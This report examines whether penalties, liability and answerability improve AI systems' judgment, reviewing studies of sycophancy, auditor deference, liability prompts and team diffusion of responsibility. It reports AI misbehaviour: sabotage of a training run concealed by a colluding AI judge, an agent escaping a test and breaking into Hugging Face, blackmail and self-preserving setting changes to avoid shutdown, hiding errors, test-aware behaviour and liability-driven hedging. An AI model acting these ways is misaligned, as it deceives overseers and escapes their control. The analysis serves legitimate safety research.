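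Even a large enough penalty can backfire if the agent thinks accepting it entitles the agent to break the rule. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes research by Gneezy and Rustichini on daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw the fine as permission to be late.

A penalised agent might copy itself and register under a new name, much as some company directors abandon an indebted company and open another. Leibo and colleagues consider several ways to prevent this, including permanent identities, forfeitable deposits, and records of which agents created which.

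### Systems with nothing to lose

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, doubts that penalties can deter the AI systems people use today. A scientist who relaxes a check to make a failing simulation look successful knows that she could damage her career. An AI agent doing the same job may predict equally well that the change will hide a fault, but it has no career to protect. Engineers can retrain, restrict or shut down the agent afterwards, which is a useful repair but puts no pressure on the agent while it is choosing.

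According to DeBardeleben, most AI systems in use lack lasting preferences about their own future. Developers could try to give a system a strong interest in its own survival, but then it might resist shutdown or conceal its defects to keep its authority. He concludes that penalties could work only if authorities could impose them reliably and without giving the system new reasons to escape control.

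Arbel and colleagues make a good case that sanctions can deter an AI agent that doesn't care about itself, because losing its budget would get in the way of almost any goal. But this makes evasion a bigger problem, since an agent that protects its budget for the sake of a goal has a reason to hide any mistake that would cost it money. Arbel and colleagues themselves expect agents facing liability to obscure who was involved.

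A system could avoid sanctions more easily when giving moral advice, by pleasing whoever is most likely to complain. If the upstairs tenants can afford a lawyer and the ground-floor tenants can't, the system would best protect its fund by calling the lift charge fair.

DeBardeleben would rather build checks around the system, so that the process proposing an action is never the only one reviewing it. He warns that a second model isn't automatically an independent check. In simulated tests by Anthropic, a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI judge declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection.

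### Liability for developers and deployers

Developers and deployers have something to lose, so the law can put pressure on them without any theory of what an AI system wants. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Companies would probably make this argument more often if AI systems had their own funds, so any law that made AI systems liable would have to specify when their owners remained liable too. Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

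California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. In one incident behind the suit, which DeBardeleben describes, an agent escaped from an OpenAI test of hacking ability that July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody directed each of its roughly 17,600 actions, but OpenAI had told it to pursue advanced attacks, made it less likely to refuse, and relied on a barrier that failed. OpenAI could have changed all three, which is a good reason to aim the penalty at the company.

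Some members of the US Congress want to write such liability into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. An agent that breaks into a company's servers fits that description much better than a model that gives bad advice about a lift charge.

Liability for advice could make the advice worse. People on the ground floor may complain if a model calls the charge fair, and people upstairs may complain if it calls the charge unfair. A model that says "it depends on your values", or declines to answer, is much harder to sue, but the author may then adopt an unfair plan that good advice would have stopped. Doctors seem to provide unnecessary care for a similar reason, the threat of lawsuits, and a developer could apply the same caution to millions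 of conversations by retraining one model. The effect on AI advice is only a prediction from the medical evidence. Competition would limit such hedging and refusals, because people can take their questions to a model that answers them.

It is also unsettled whether a business that deploys an agent should pay for harm it causes, even when the business wasn't careless. Blycha and colleagues warn that such a rule would discourage businesses from using agents unless they had practical ways to manage and insure the risk. DeBardeleben supports holding companies liable but points out that a lawsuit comes after the harm. The company still has to respond to the threat of a lawsuit by building checks that can stop an action beforehand.

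### A promotion for an AI auditor

Whether having something at stake changes an AI system's judgment is partly an empirical question. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) put models in a position much like the housing adviser's, where someone with influence over their career disagrees with them.

Each model played a senior associate auditing a fictional manufacturer. It had to estimate how much the company should set aside for losses such as unpaid bills, and management's figure was always lower than the audit team expected. In one case, management had set aside $850,000 and the team expected between $1.9 million and $2 million. Wang wrote six cases, each with and without documents supporting management's explanation, and ran every version three times. Some of the eight models were tested at more than one level of reasoning, which made twelve settings.

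After giving its estimate, the model received a follow-up message. In about 95% of the 9,050 follow-ups analyzed, someone called the estimate too high or too low and asked the model to reconsider, but offered no reason or new evidence. The challenger was the partner in charge of the audit, another associate, a reviewer from another firm, or the client's chief financial officer. The remaining follow-ups were control messages that only asked the model to confirm or revise its estimate.

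The models had responded sensibly to evidence before anyone challenged them. They stayed close to the audit team's figure when management offered only an explanation, and in eleven of the twelve settings they moved significantly towards management's figure when documents supported it.

The partner's disagreement significantly changed the average estimate in nine settings, even though it contained no evidence. Disagreement from the other associate and from the outside reviewer each did so in seven. The size of the change varied widely. On a scale where 0 is management's figure and 100 is the middle of the team's range, the partner's disagreement moved the average estimate from Google's Gemma 4 with reasoning 67 points more than the control message did. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the difference was only 1.4 points, which could easily be chance.

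The client had much less influence when it argued in its own favour. When the financial officer pushed for a lower figure, the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never lowered their estimates, though Claude Haiku 5.5 did about a third of the time. The models seem to have discounted the one challenger with an obvious interest in the answer. GPT-6 and Opus also yielded almost entirely to challenges that pushed them towards the more cautious figure.

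Models that changed their estimates usually justified the new figure by citing the case materials, and only a minority mentioned the challenger. Someone who read only the final explanation would probably think the model had found a better estimate on its own.

Wang then added a career incentive to some of the messages. The partner mentioned that promotions were coming up and that the model was the front runner, or the financial officer mentioned a job opening and praised the model's work. Other messages contained neutral filler of about the same length, such as news that a team meeting had moved to Thursday.

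The career hint made models yield 5.8 points less on average than the filler did, or about $64,000 less for the $850,000 allowance. It also made them 41 percentage points more likely to escalate (raise the matter with a manager or partner before deciding). The table shows the change in each setting.

| Model setting | Yielding to the challenge, in points | Escalation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
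| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning | −0.7 | +84.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol, no reasoning | −3.3 | +65.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol, low reasoning | −2.6 | +66.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol, high reasoning | −1.4 | +68.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna, low reasoning | −1.1 | +57.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −1.5 | +57.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −4.1 | +8.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −4.4 | +15.3 |
| Gemma 4, no reasoning | −10.4 | +9.7 |
| Gemma 4, reasoning | −31.9 | +27.1 |
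| Qwen3.8, no reasoning | −1.9 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3.8, reasoning | −6.0 | +29.2 |

The two averages come largely from different models. Excluding Gemma 4 with reasoning, the average reduction in yielding is only 3.4 points. GPT-6 and Opus yielded little even without the hint, and mostly responded to it by escalating.

Both career hints also praised the model, which makes the fall in yielding hard to interpret. An early version of the partner's filler said that the working papers were in good order, and this alone reduced yielding. Compared with that version, the hint significantly reduced yielding in only four settings. Even the neutral filler made models yield less than a bare challenge did, so almost any extra sentence may have weakened the pressure. The rise in escalation is harder to explain this way, because the neutral filler didn't produce it.

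The stake was also fictional, since no model could become a manager or take a job with the client. A model that wanted the job would presumably have yielded more. The results look more like models applying what they had learned about auditors' ethics. The GPT-6 and Claude models almost always described the client's job hint as a threat to their independence, but Opus never described the partner's promotion hint that way. The auditing profession's code also lists employment with a client as a threat, but not promotion within the firm. An AI adviser on repair plans would have no such code for deciding which favours to report.

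The cases had no correct answer, so Wang measured how far the estimates moved, not whether they improved. A partner with long experience might well have been right. Still, when a model changes its estimate because of a partner's unsupported opinion, the partner gets his own view back as if it were an independent one.

### Telling a model who is liable

In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026; a different Wang) told agents outright who would be responsible for the outcome. Each agent faced a dilemma in coding, health care, finance or cybersecurity that was designed to tempt it. It could choose among three acceptable actions and three harmful ones, such as disabling warnings to hide an error, while another model described the consequences of each step. The researchers counted how many runs ended with the agent choosing the worst option.

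This happened in 70.3% of runs when the prompt didn't mention responsibility, 57.6% when the prompt made the agent liable, and 76.9% when the prompt made the user liable. If the increase is real, a company that tells its model that customers bear all responsibility could be making the model less careful.

The pattern fits deterrence, but nobody penalised an agent, and the mention of liability may simply have reminded agents to be careful. Agents told they were liable still chose the harmful ending in more than half of the runs. The warnings they received during the task could matter much more. When the simulated environment gave minor warnings instead of severe ones, the share of harmful endings rose from 70.3% to 98.7%.

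### Threats, tips and replacement

Many companies write incentives into their prompts, such as "you are graded on accuracy". *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that such statements had little effect in four tasks where they only repeated an aim the model already had. The paper does not conclude that incentives never matter. It separately considers incentives built into the task, such as an expected penalty deducted from the model's score in a bargaining game.

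*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one set of results in which promises and threats about money did not improve performance. A small Mistral model scored 5.11 with no incentive, 5.06 when the prompt threatened it with losing money, and 5.01 when the prompt promised it money. The threat made its answers about 4% longer and raised its rating of its own motivation before the task from 81 to 89, so anyone relying on that rating would have thought the threat was working.

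Money may be the wrong stake for a language model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested outcomes that models do prefer. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts and other texts under pairs of prompts that differed only in the promised result of success, such as the number of lives saved. Judges who couldn't see the promised results compared the texts. The study reports a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour.

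These three studies mostly measured how well models perform, while the liability prompts affected which action a model chose. A prompt can probably change which of two available options a model chooses more easily than it can make the model better at a task.

Models have behaved more drastically when their own future was threatened. Arbel and colleagues describe published tests in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, agents chose the harmful ending in 72.8% of runs where their own survival was at stake, for example by changing a system's settings so that they could keep running. But the rate was 75.4% in runs where the harm served someone they worked for, so the threat of shutdown didn't obviously lead to harm more often than other temptations in the same simulations.

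In tests that gave AI models a harmful way to avoid a loss, some models took it. Arbel and colleagues see this as evidence that AI systems have goals of their own, which penalties could influence. It also supports DeBardeleben's fear that AI systems would evade sanctions. A sanction would improve a system's conduct only if behaving well were the easiest way to avoid it, and authorities can't guarantee that when they don't know what the system has done.

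The evidence on career hints, liability, money and replacement all comes from experiments that changed what models read without changing their weights. A sanction that led a developer to retrain the model could change its later behaviour even if the model had never expected a penalty. Leibo and colleagues mean this when they describe sanctions as corrective feedback. But retraining changes every copy of the model, including those that did nothing wrong. And if a company responds to a tenant's successful lawsuit by rewarding answers that nobody sues over, the model will learn to give those answers.

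### Responsibility without a penalty

Clearly assigning responsibility can change what AI agents do, even without a penalty. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the models had to decide how to trade lives against money.

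A single agent usually put more weight on catching sepsis than a team did. The teams had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the team's programs was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two other models.

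Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the whole program less often, so they found fewer of its failures. When they found one, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or treat it as someone else's job.

The researchers tried several remedies. In one, the manager made a single coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any part of it. In another, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. The table shows, in percentage points, how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than an ordinary team. The last column shows how much of the gain remained after the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

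| Arrangement | Gain over an ordinary team | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Naming a lead seems to have helped mainly because someone then tested the program and fixed its faults. The document seems to have helped by making the coders more cautious in general. The effect of naming a lead varied across models, and the most reliable remedy was to combine a named lead with the document.

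Telling all eight coders that they were personally responsible for safety, and that they should fix any problem they saw, did not reliably close the gap. Assigning responsibility in a prompt evidently works better when the prompt goes to one agent whose main job is to act on it. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help either, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. DeBardeleben would probably expect this result, since all of the reviewers ran on the same model as the coders.

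A cautious lead could raise the score simply by treating more patients, so catching more cases doesn't necessarily mean judging better. Srinivasan and colleagues took the single agent's trade-off as their target, which makes sense only if that trade-off was a good one. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the lead alone helped inconsistently, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap.

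Their third task came closest to moral judgment. Teams wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, whose requests ranged from managing a factory's waste to getting around international sanctions. With Claude Opus 4.1, proposals from a team with an independent ethics lead received higher ethics ratings than those from a single agent. But the rater was another Claude model, using principles that Anthropic had written for Claude, so Anthropic had trained the team, its ethics lead and the rater on what counts as an ethical answer.

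## Do the human findings carry over to AI?

The evidence about people could support arguments both for and against sanctioning an AI adviser for its moral verdicts. The threat of an audit made Indonesian road officials steal less, but American judges who could lose an election gave sentences that varied with how close the election was. Which example is the better guide depends on whether AI systems go wrong for the same reasons as people.

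### Two arguments about stakes

Both arguments below are reconstructions that combine claims from different authors. The deterrence argument holds that stakes improve judgment:

1. A judge with nothing to lose is careless.
2. A sanction gives an AI system something to lose.
3. The system can avoid the sanction only by judging well.
4. So sanctions improve an AI system's judgment.

Arbel and colleagues come closest to defending this, but they mean harms such as fraud and unauthorised access to networks, not opinions about fairness. Lu and colleagues want biased moral reasoning to carry greater consequences, which is closer in subject, but they are writing about people.

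The conformity argument holds that stakes corrupt judgment:

1. A sanction for a moral verdict depends on an evaluator, who decides whether the verdict was bad.
2. The AI system can infer what the evaluator thinks.
3. AI systems seek approval much as people do.
4. So sanctions move the system's verdicts towards the evaluator's opinion, right or wrong.

Tetlock told Government Executive that accountability can be harmful, and his first example was people who cope with it by deferring to others' judgment.

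Both conclusions could be true. Sanctions might make an adviser read the repair bills more carefully and also make the adviser more inclined to please others when judging who should pay them.

### Whether carelessness is the problem

People are careless partly because thinking is tiring. Language models don't get tired from repeating a task, but AI systems still skip work. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, agents in teams often failed to test the whole program. Putting one agent in charge fixed much of this without any penalty, so the cause was probably unclear responsibility rather than a lack of penalties.

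A small test in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) fits the deterrence argument better. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When a line at the start of the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it). The result is tentative, and the line may have hinted at the task's purpose. But the result suggests that a capable model can behave better when it expects scrutiny, even if nobody mentions a penalty, and that tests can make such a model look better than it is.

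An evaluator can check whether a model cheated on a task. The moral errors that researchers have found in models mostly have other causes. For example, a model may blame a stranger for conduct it excuses in a user, even though it read the whole story both times. More effort might help, but Tetlock and Boettger's dilution experiment showed that effort alone isn't enough for good judgment.

The claim that a sanction gives an AI system something to lose also holds only for some systems. Arbel and colleagues expect agents to run for longer and with less supervision, and such an agent would need its money and computing power to keep working. An adviser that answers one question about a lift and then stops has no continuing project for a fine to interrupt. Its developer could still retrain it, but any change in its answers would then come from the retraining, whether or not the adviser had anything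 to lose.

### What a sanction tracks

Suppose the person who wrote the repair plan can fine the adviser. He fines it once for overlooking that the ground-floor flats have their own entrance, and again for calling equal shares unfair. Anyone can check the first complaint by walking round the building. The second fine is based on his opinion of what is fair, so it is justified only to the extent that his opinion is right.

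A defender of sanctions can reply that evaluators may have better judgment than the system. If they are right about fairness 90% of the time and the system 70%, a system that learned to copy them would improve. This probably describes much of what developers have achieved. A model that rated cheating a flatmate as acceptable would improve by conforming to ordinary raters.

However, the improvement stops when the system judges as well as its evaluators. Once it copies them, they learn nothing from its agreement, just as the author in the worked example learns nothing from an adviser who always takes the author's side. Nobody can show that the evaluators are right 90% of the time, because that would require an independent list of correct moral answers.

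Evaluators could still sanction an adviser over the parts of its work that anyone can check. They could score its forecasts, or publish rules beforehand that require it to read both sides' letters and report any gift. The adviser would have to do these parts of the job well to avoid a sanction, whereas avoiding one over its verdict on fairness would require satisfying whoever imposes the sanction.

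### Effort, approval and self-image

Tetlock attributed conformity to people's desire to save effort and gain approval. People also defend what they have already said, partly to protect their self-image. Tetlock traced this response to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and conduct conflict. Some of these motives resemble features of trained models more closely than others do.

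The human motive of saving effort has only a weak counterpart in language models. A model does roughly the same amount of computing for each fragment of text it writes, so agreeing with the author takes about as much computing as disagreeing in a reply of the same length. A model could save work by reasoning less before it answers, and a developer who rewarded brevity might encourage that, but agreeing would be only one of many ways to be brief.

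The desire for approval has the closest counterpart in AI, because developers train models on ratings. But those ratings changed the model's weights in the past, so its agreeableness may be a habit rather than the current desire for approval that people usually have, much as a former waiter might still apologise to strangers. A model acting from habit would be agreeable to anyone, while one seeking approval would focus on people with power over it. Models agree with users who can do little for them, and in Wang's audit experiment they yielded less when given a hint about promotion. Both findings look more like habit. Fable 5.2's response to being told about a benchmark looks more like approval-seeking, or at least like sensitivity to who is watching.

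AI systems behave as though they wanted approval, but perhaps for a different reason than people do. If a system agrees with users out of habit, a developer can prevent this by hiding the user's opinion. A system that pursued approval would look for clues to the hidden opinion, and a larger sanction would give it more reason to look.

Self-image has the weakest counterpart in AI. Tetlock's participants defended the opinions they had stated, while models often abandon theirs when someone pushes back without giving an argument. Something like defensive bolstering may still happen within one answer. A model that begins with "unfair" will probably go on to list reasons why, because text that opens with a verdict usually continues by supporting it. But a developer can always ask a fresh copy of the model that hasn't committed to a view, which isn't possible with a person.

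The human findings about conformity therefore seem to carry over better than those about bolstering. Preemptive self-criticism is harder to predict. People rehearse objections because they expect to face someone who might raise them. A model might do the same when told that a critic will read its answer, since it has learned from much writing by people who expected critics. Or it might just adopt the tone of a careful person.

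### Whether an AI's audience can be unknown

Experimenters could hide a partner's politics from Tetlock's participants by not mentioning them, but a language model can often work out a user's politics without being told. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, a 2025 study of ChatGPT's answers to users with different implied politics, reports that the answers matched political views the users had never stated. A model may even infer an opinion from an identity label alone. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model told only a user's identity must guess the user's opinion from a stereotype before it can move towards that opinion.

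Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) ran the closest parallel to Tetlock's comparison of known and unknown audiences in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Thirty-eight American college students used a chatbot for two weeks, making an average of 90 queries each. Two models then wrote political explanations with and without access to a student's past conversation, and the student rated how well each explanation reflected their views.

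The conversation made the explanations mirror a student's views more only when the model could infer those views. The increase was then about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Of the students, 71% said GPT-4.1 Mini understood their politics at least somewhat accurately, and 45% said the same of Claude Sonnet 4.

This looks much like Tetlock's result, in which people moved towards a partner's views only if they knew what those views were. But the same students rated both how well the model understood them and how well its explanations reflected their views, so those who felt understood may have rated both generously. Jain and colleagues also didn't randomly decide whose views the model could infer, so students who revealed their politics may have differed from the rest in other ways.

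A developer can remove the user's past conversations, but that doesn't hide the evaluator's preferences from the model. Training on many people's ratings may leave a model with habits that suit a typical rater, so even an anonymous reviewer's preferences are partly familiar. Models also often suspect that they are being tested. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one test.

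A model that suspects it is being tested can make a good guess at what the testers want, because developers publish their standards. In its constitution for Claude, a document describing how it wants its models to behave, Anthropic asks Claude to act consistently whether or not it thinks it is being observed. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, argues that the company has not shown how far Mythos 5.2 does this. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic's internal readings indicated that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. The choices may have become better or only more acceptable to Anthropic.

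An AI system's audience can probably be unknown in a way that matters only if the possible reviewers disagree about a case and nobody has yet chosen between them. The system's best guess about its audience then won't favour either answer. If the reviewers all agree, hiding their names makes no difference, because the system can predict their view without knowing which of them will review it.

### An adviser among slaveholders

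In an invented case, an AI adviser works in a society that permits slavery. A planter asks whether it would be wrong to sell a nine-year-old boy to pay a debt while keeping the boy's mother. Slaveholders will evaluate the answer, but the adviser doesn't know which ones.

In theory, this audience is close to the one Lerner and Tetlock recommend. The adviser knows before it answers that it will have to justify itself. The evaluators know how plantations work, want what they regard as the right answer, care about the reasoning and have legal authority to ask for it. The adviser can't tell what any of them thinks about this sale.

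It can be almost certain, though, that they all believe people can be property. If it prepares for their objections, it will expect questions about the boy's price, other ways to pay the debt and whether his mother will still work, but not about whether it is wrong to sell a person. Its answer could connect the expected considerations well enough to score high on integrative complexity and still leave out that moral question, which matters most.

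Sanctions would make this adviser worse. If it called the sale wrong, the evaluators would penalise it for the correct answer. Telling the adviser that they wanted accuracy wouldn't help, because they sincerely believe their own view is accurate. Some might privately doubt that slavery is right, but they answer to their neighbours and could easily mark the adviser down anyway.

Removing the sanctions wouldn't be enough either, because the adviser would have learned from the society's laws, sermons and newspapers. People who accepted slavery wrote most of these, and the adviser might just repeat them even if it faced no penalty. But the same texts might also include the testimony of people who had escaped, or the common belief that a man is entitled to what he earns, and an adviser could notice that these contradict the acceptance of slavery. If the developers trained it on the result, each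 penalty for pointing out the contradiction would make it less likely to do so again.

A defender of sanctions can object that the example is unfair because readers already know the evaluators are wrong. In a society that accepted slavery, it might be hard to tell an adviser that had recognized slavery as wrong from one that had malfunctioned, because both would reject what respectable people believed. The independence that lets an adviser condemn slavery would also let a faulty one keep defending murder after everyone had corrected it.

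This is a strong objection to AI systems that act on their own moral views against everyone else's. It is weaker against an adviser that only states its verdict and leaves the decision to people. Such an adviser could not stop the sale, so a mistaken verdict would do less damage, but the boy might not be saved even if the adviser correctly called the sale wrong.

### An arbitrator that gives its reasons first

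In a second invented case, an AI arbitrator has to settle the lift dispute. The landlord wants equal shares and the ground-floor tenants refuse to pay. The arbitrator writes its reasons and then its verdict. A clerk seals both before drawing a reviewer by lot from a pool that includes a tenants' lawyer, a property manager and a retired judge.

The order of these steps follows the best evidence from people. The arbitrator knows from the start that someone will review its work, and it reasons before it commits to a decision. It can't tailor its reasons to the property manager because the clerk hasn't drawn her name yet. It could try to suit the whole pool of reviewers, but the lawyer and the manager want different things.

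A pool of reviewers with opposing views may still favour vague answers, since models sometimes avoid taking a position. The clerk could require answers to give a sum for each household. Even then, charging the ground floor half of an equal share might be the answer least likely to anger any reviewer, whether or not it is fair.

During the review, a human arbitrator would probably defend the sealed verdict, but a model might abandon it as soon as the property manager called it naïve. The clerk could detect the change by checking the sealed copy. To test whether the manager's argument or her role had caused it, the clerk could give a fresh copy of the model the same objection in the name of the tenants' lawyer.

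The arrangement also depends on who is in the reviewer pool. If a landlords' association supplies all the reviewers, and the arbitrator can tell this from the case file, it is again in the position of the adviser among slaveholders. It has enough information to please the reviewer even without knowing her name.

This procedure does not penalise the arbitrator. Most of the benefit would come from when the arbitrator learns things and who might read its reasons.

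### Reasons without penalties

The arbitrator suggests a middle position, in which an AI system must explain its reasons to varied, informed reviewers but nobody penalises it for its verdict. This position was also constructed for this report, though authors have defended parts of it.

DeBardeleben argues that a reviewer needs either a different task from the system it reviews or independent information, and sometimes a separate design as well. He describes Agent Symposium, a tool from Los Alamos National Laboratory in which several models work on the same task separately, review one another's answers and then revise their own. Separate first answers would be useful on moral questions, because a model that saw the others' verdicts early could simply agree with them. DeBardeleben is writing about systems that run scientific computing, however. He also warns that models trained on similar texts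 share many faults, so a panel on the lift charge would probably need people as well as models.

In City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, Robert Wechsler defends something similar for people in local government. He thinks elections do little to hold officials accountable for particular decisions, partly because accuracy is only one of dozens of issues in a campaign. He would require officials to ask an ethics officer for advice on any matter involving someone with whom they have a special relationship. The officer would be well informed and want accuracy, and the official wouldn't know in advance what the officer would say.

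One objection is that answerability has no effect without consequences. If the arbitrator loses nothing when its reasons turn out to be poor, it seems to have no motive to find better ones. Lu and colleagues' online participants, who faced no consequences, stayed biased.

The objection goes too far for people. Students graded their own essays more modestly when they expected to defend the grades to a reader who had no power over them. Most people want to avoid looking foolish, so an awkward conversation is already a consequence. A model may not have that wish, which makes the objection stronger for AI systems than for people.

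The best reply is that the consequences can apply to the decision instead of whoever made it. In Wechsler's scheme, the official has to follow the ethics officer's advice. Reviewers could likewise overturn the arbitrator's decision, or send it back with questions, without anyone fining, retraining or replacing the system. That would protect the tenants even if the arbitrator didn't care about being overturned. Having to write out reasons can also improve the answer before any reviewer sees it, as it did for most of the models that Feng and colleagues tested.

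However, the arbitrator may keep making the same mistakes after being overturned unless its developers train it on the reviewers' decisions. If they do, each reversal becomes a low rating and the system learns what reviewers like. One compromise would be to train it only on faults that even a reviewer who agreed with the verdict would admit, such as an invented lease clause or an ignored argument. This would make it harder for reviewers to find extra faults in reasoning whose conclusion they disliked, but it wouldn't correct mistakes that all the reviewers shared.

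The arrangement also could not avoid penalties forever. If the arbitrator sided with landlords in every case, always with tidy reasons, reviewers could keep reversing it, but eventually its operator ought to replace it, and replacement is a sanction. A rule against penalties can sensibly protect single verdicts, but not a long record of bad ones. Whoever judged that record would run the same risk of rewarding agreement, but could at least compare many cases and see whether landlords won when the facts were against them.

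Reviewers also need to be held accountable. Wechsler complains that officials who seek ethics advice usually go to the city or county attorney, who tends to know little about government ethics and to interpret the law to let officials take part if they want to. Nobody holds the attorney accountable for bad advice, and the officials can say they followed it. A company that chose and paid the reviewers of its own AI system could end up with the same problem.

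A varied panel also has to include the people its verdict would harm. Slaveholders could assemble a panel of planters, lawyers and clergymen who disagreed about almost everything except slavery. The boy's mother could tell the adviser what the planter left out of the question, but the slaveholders would be unlikely to appoint her.
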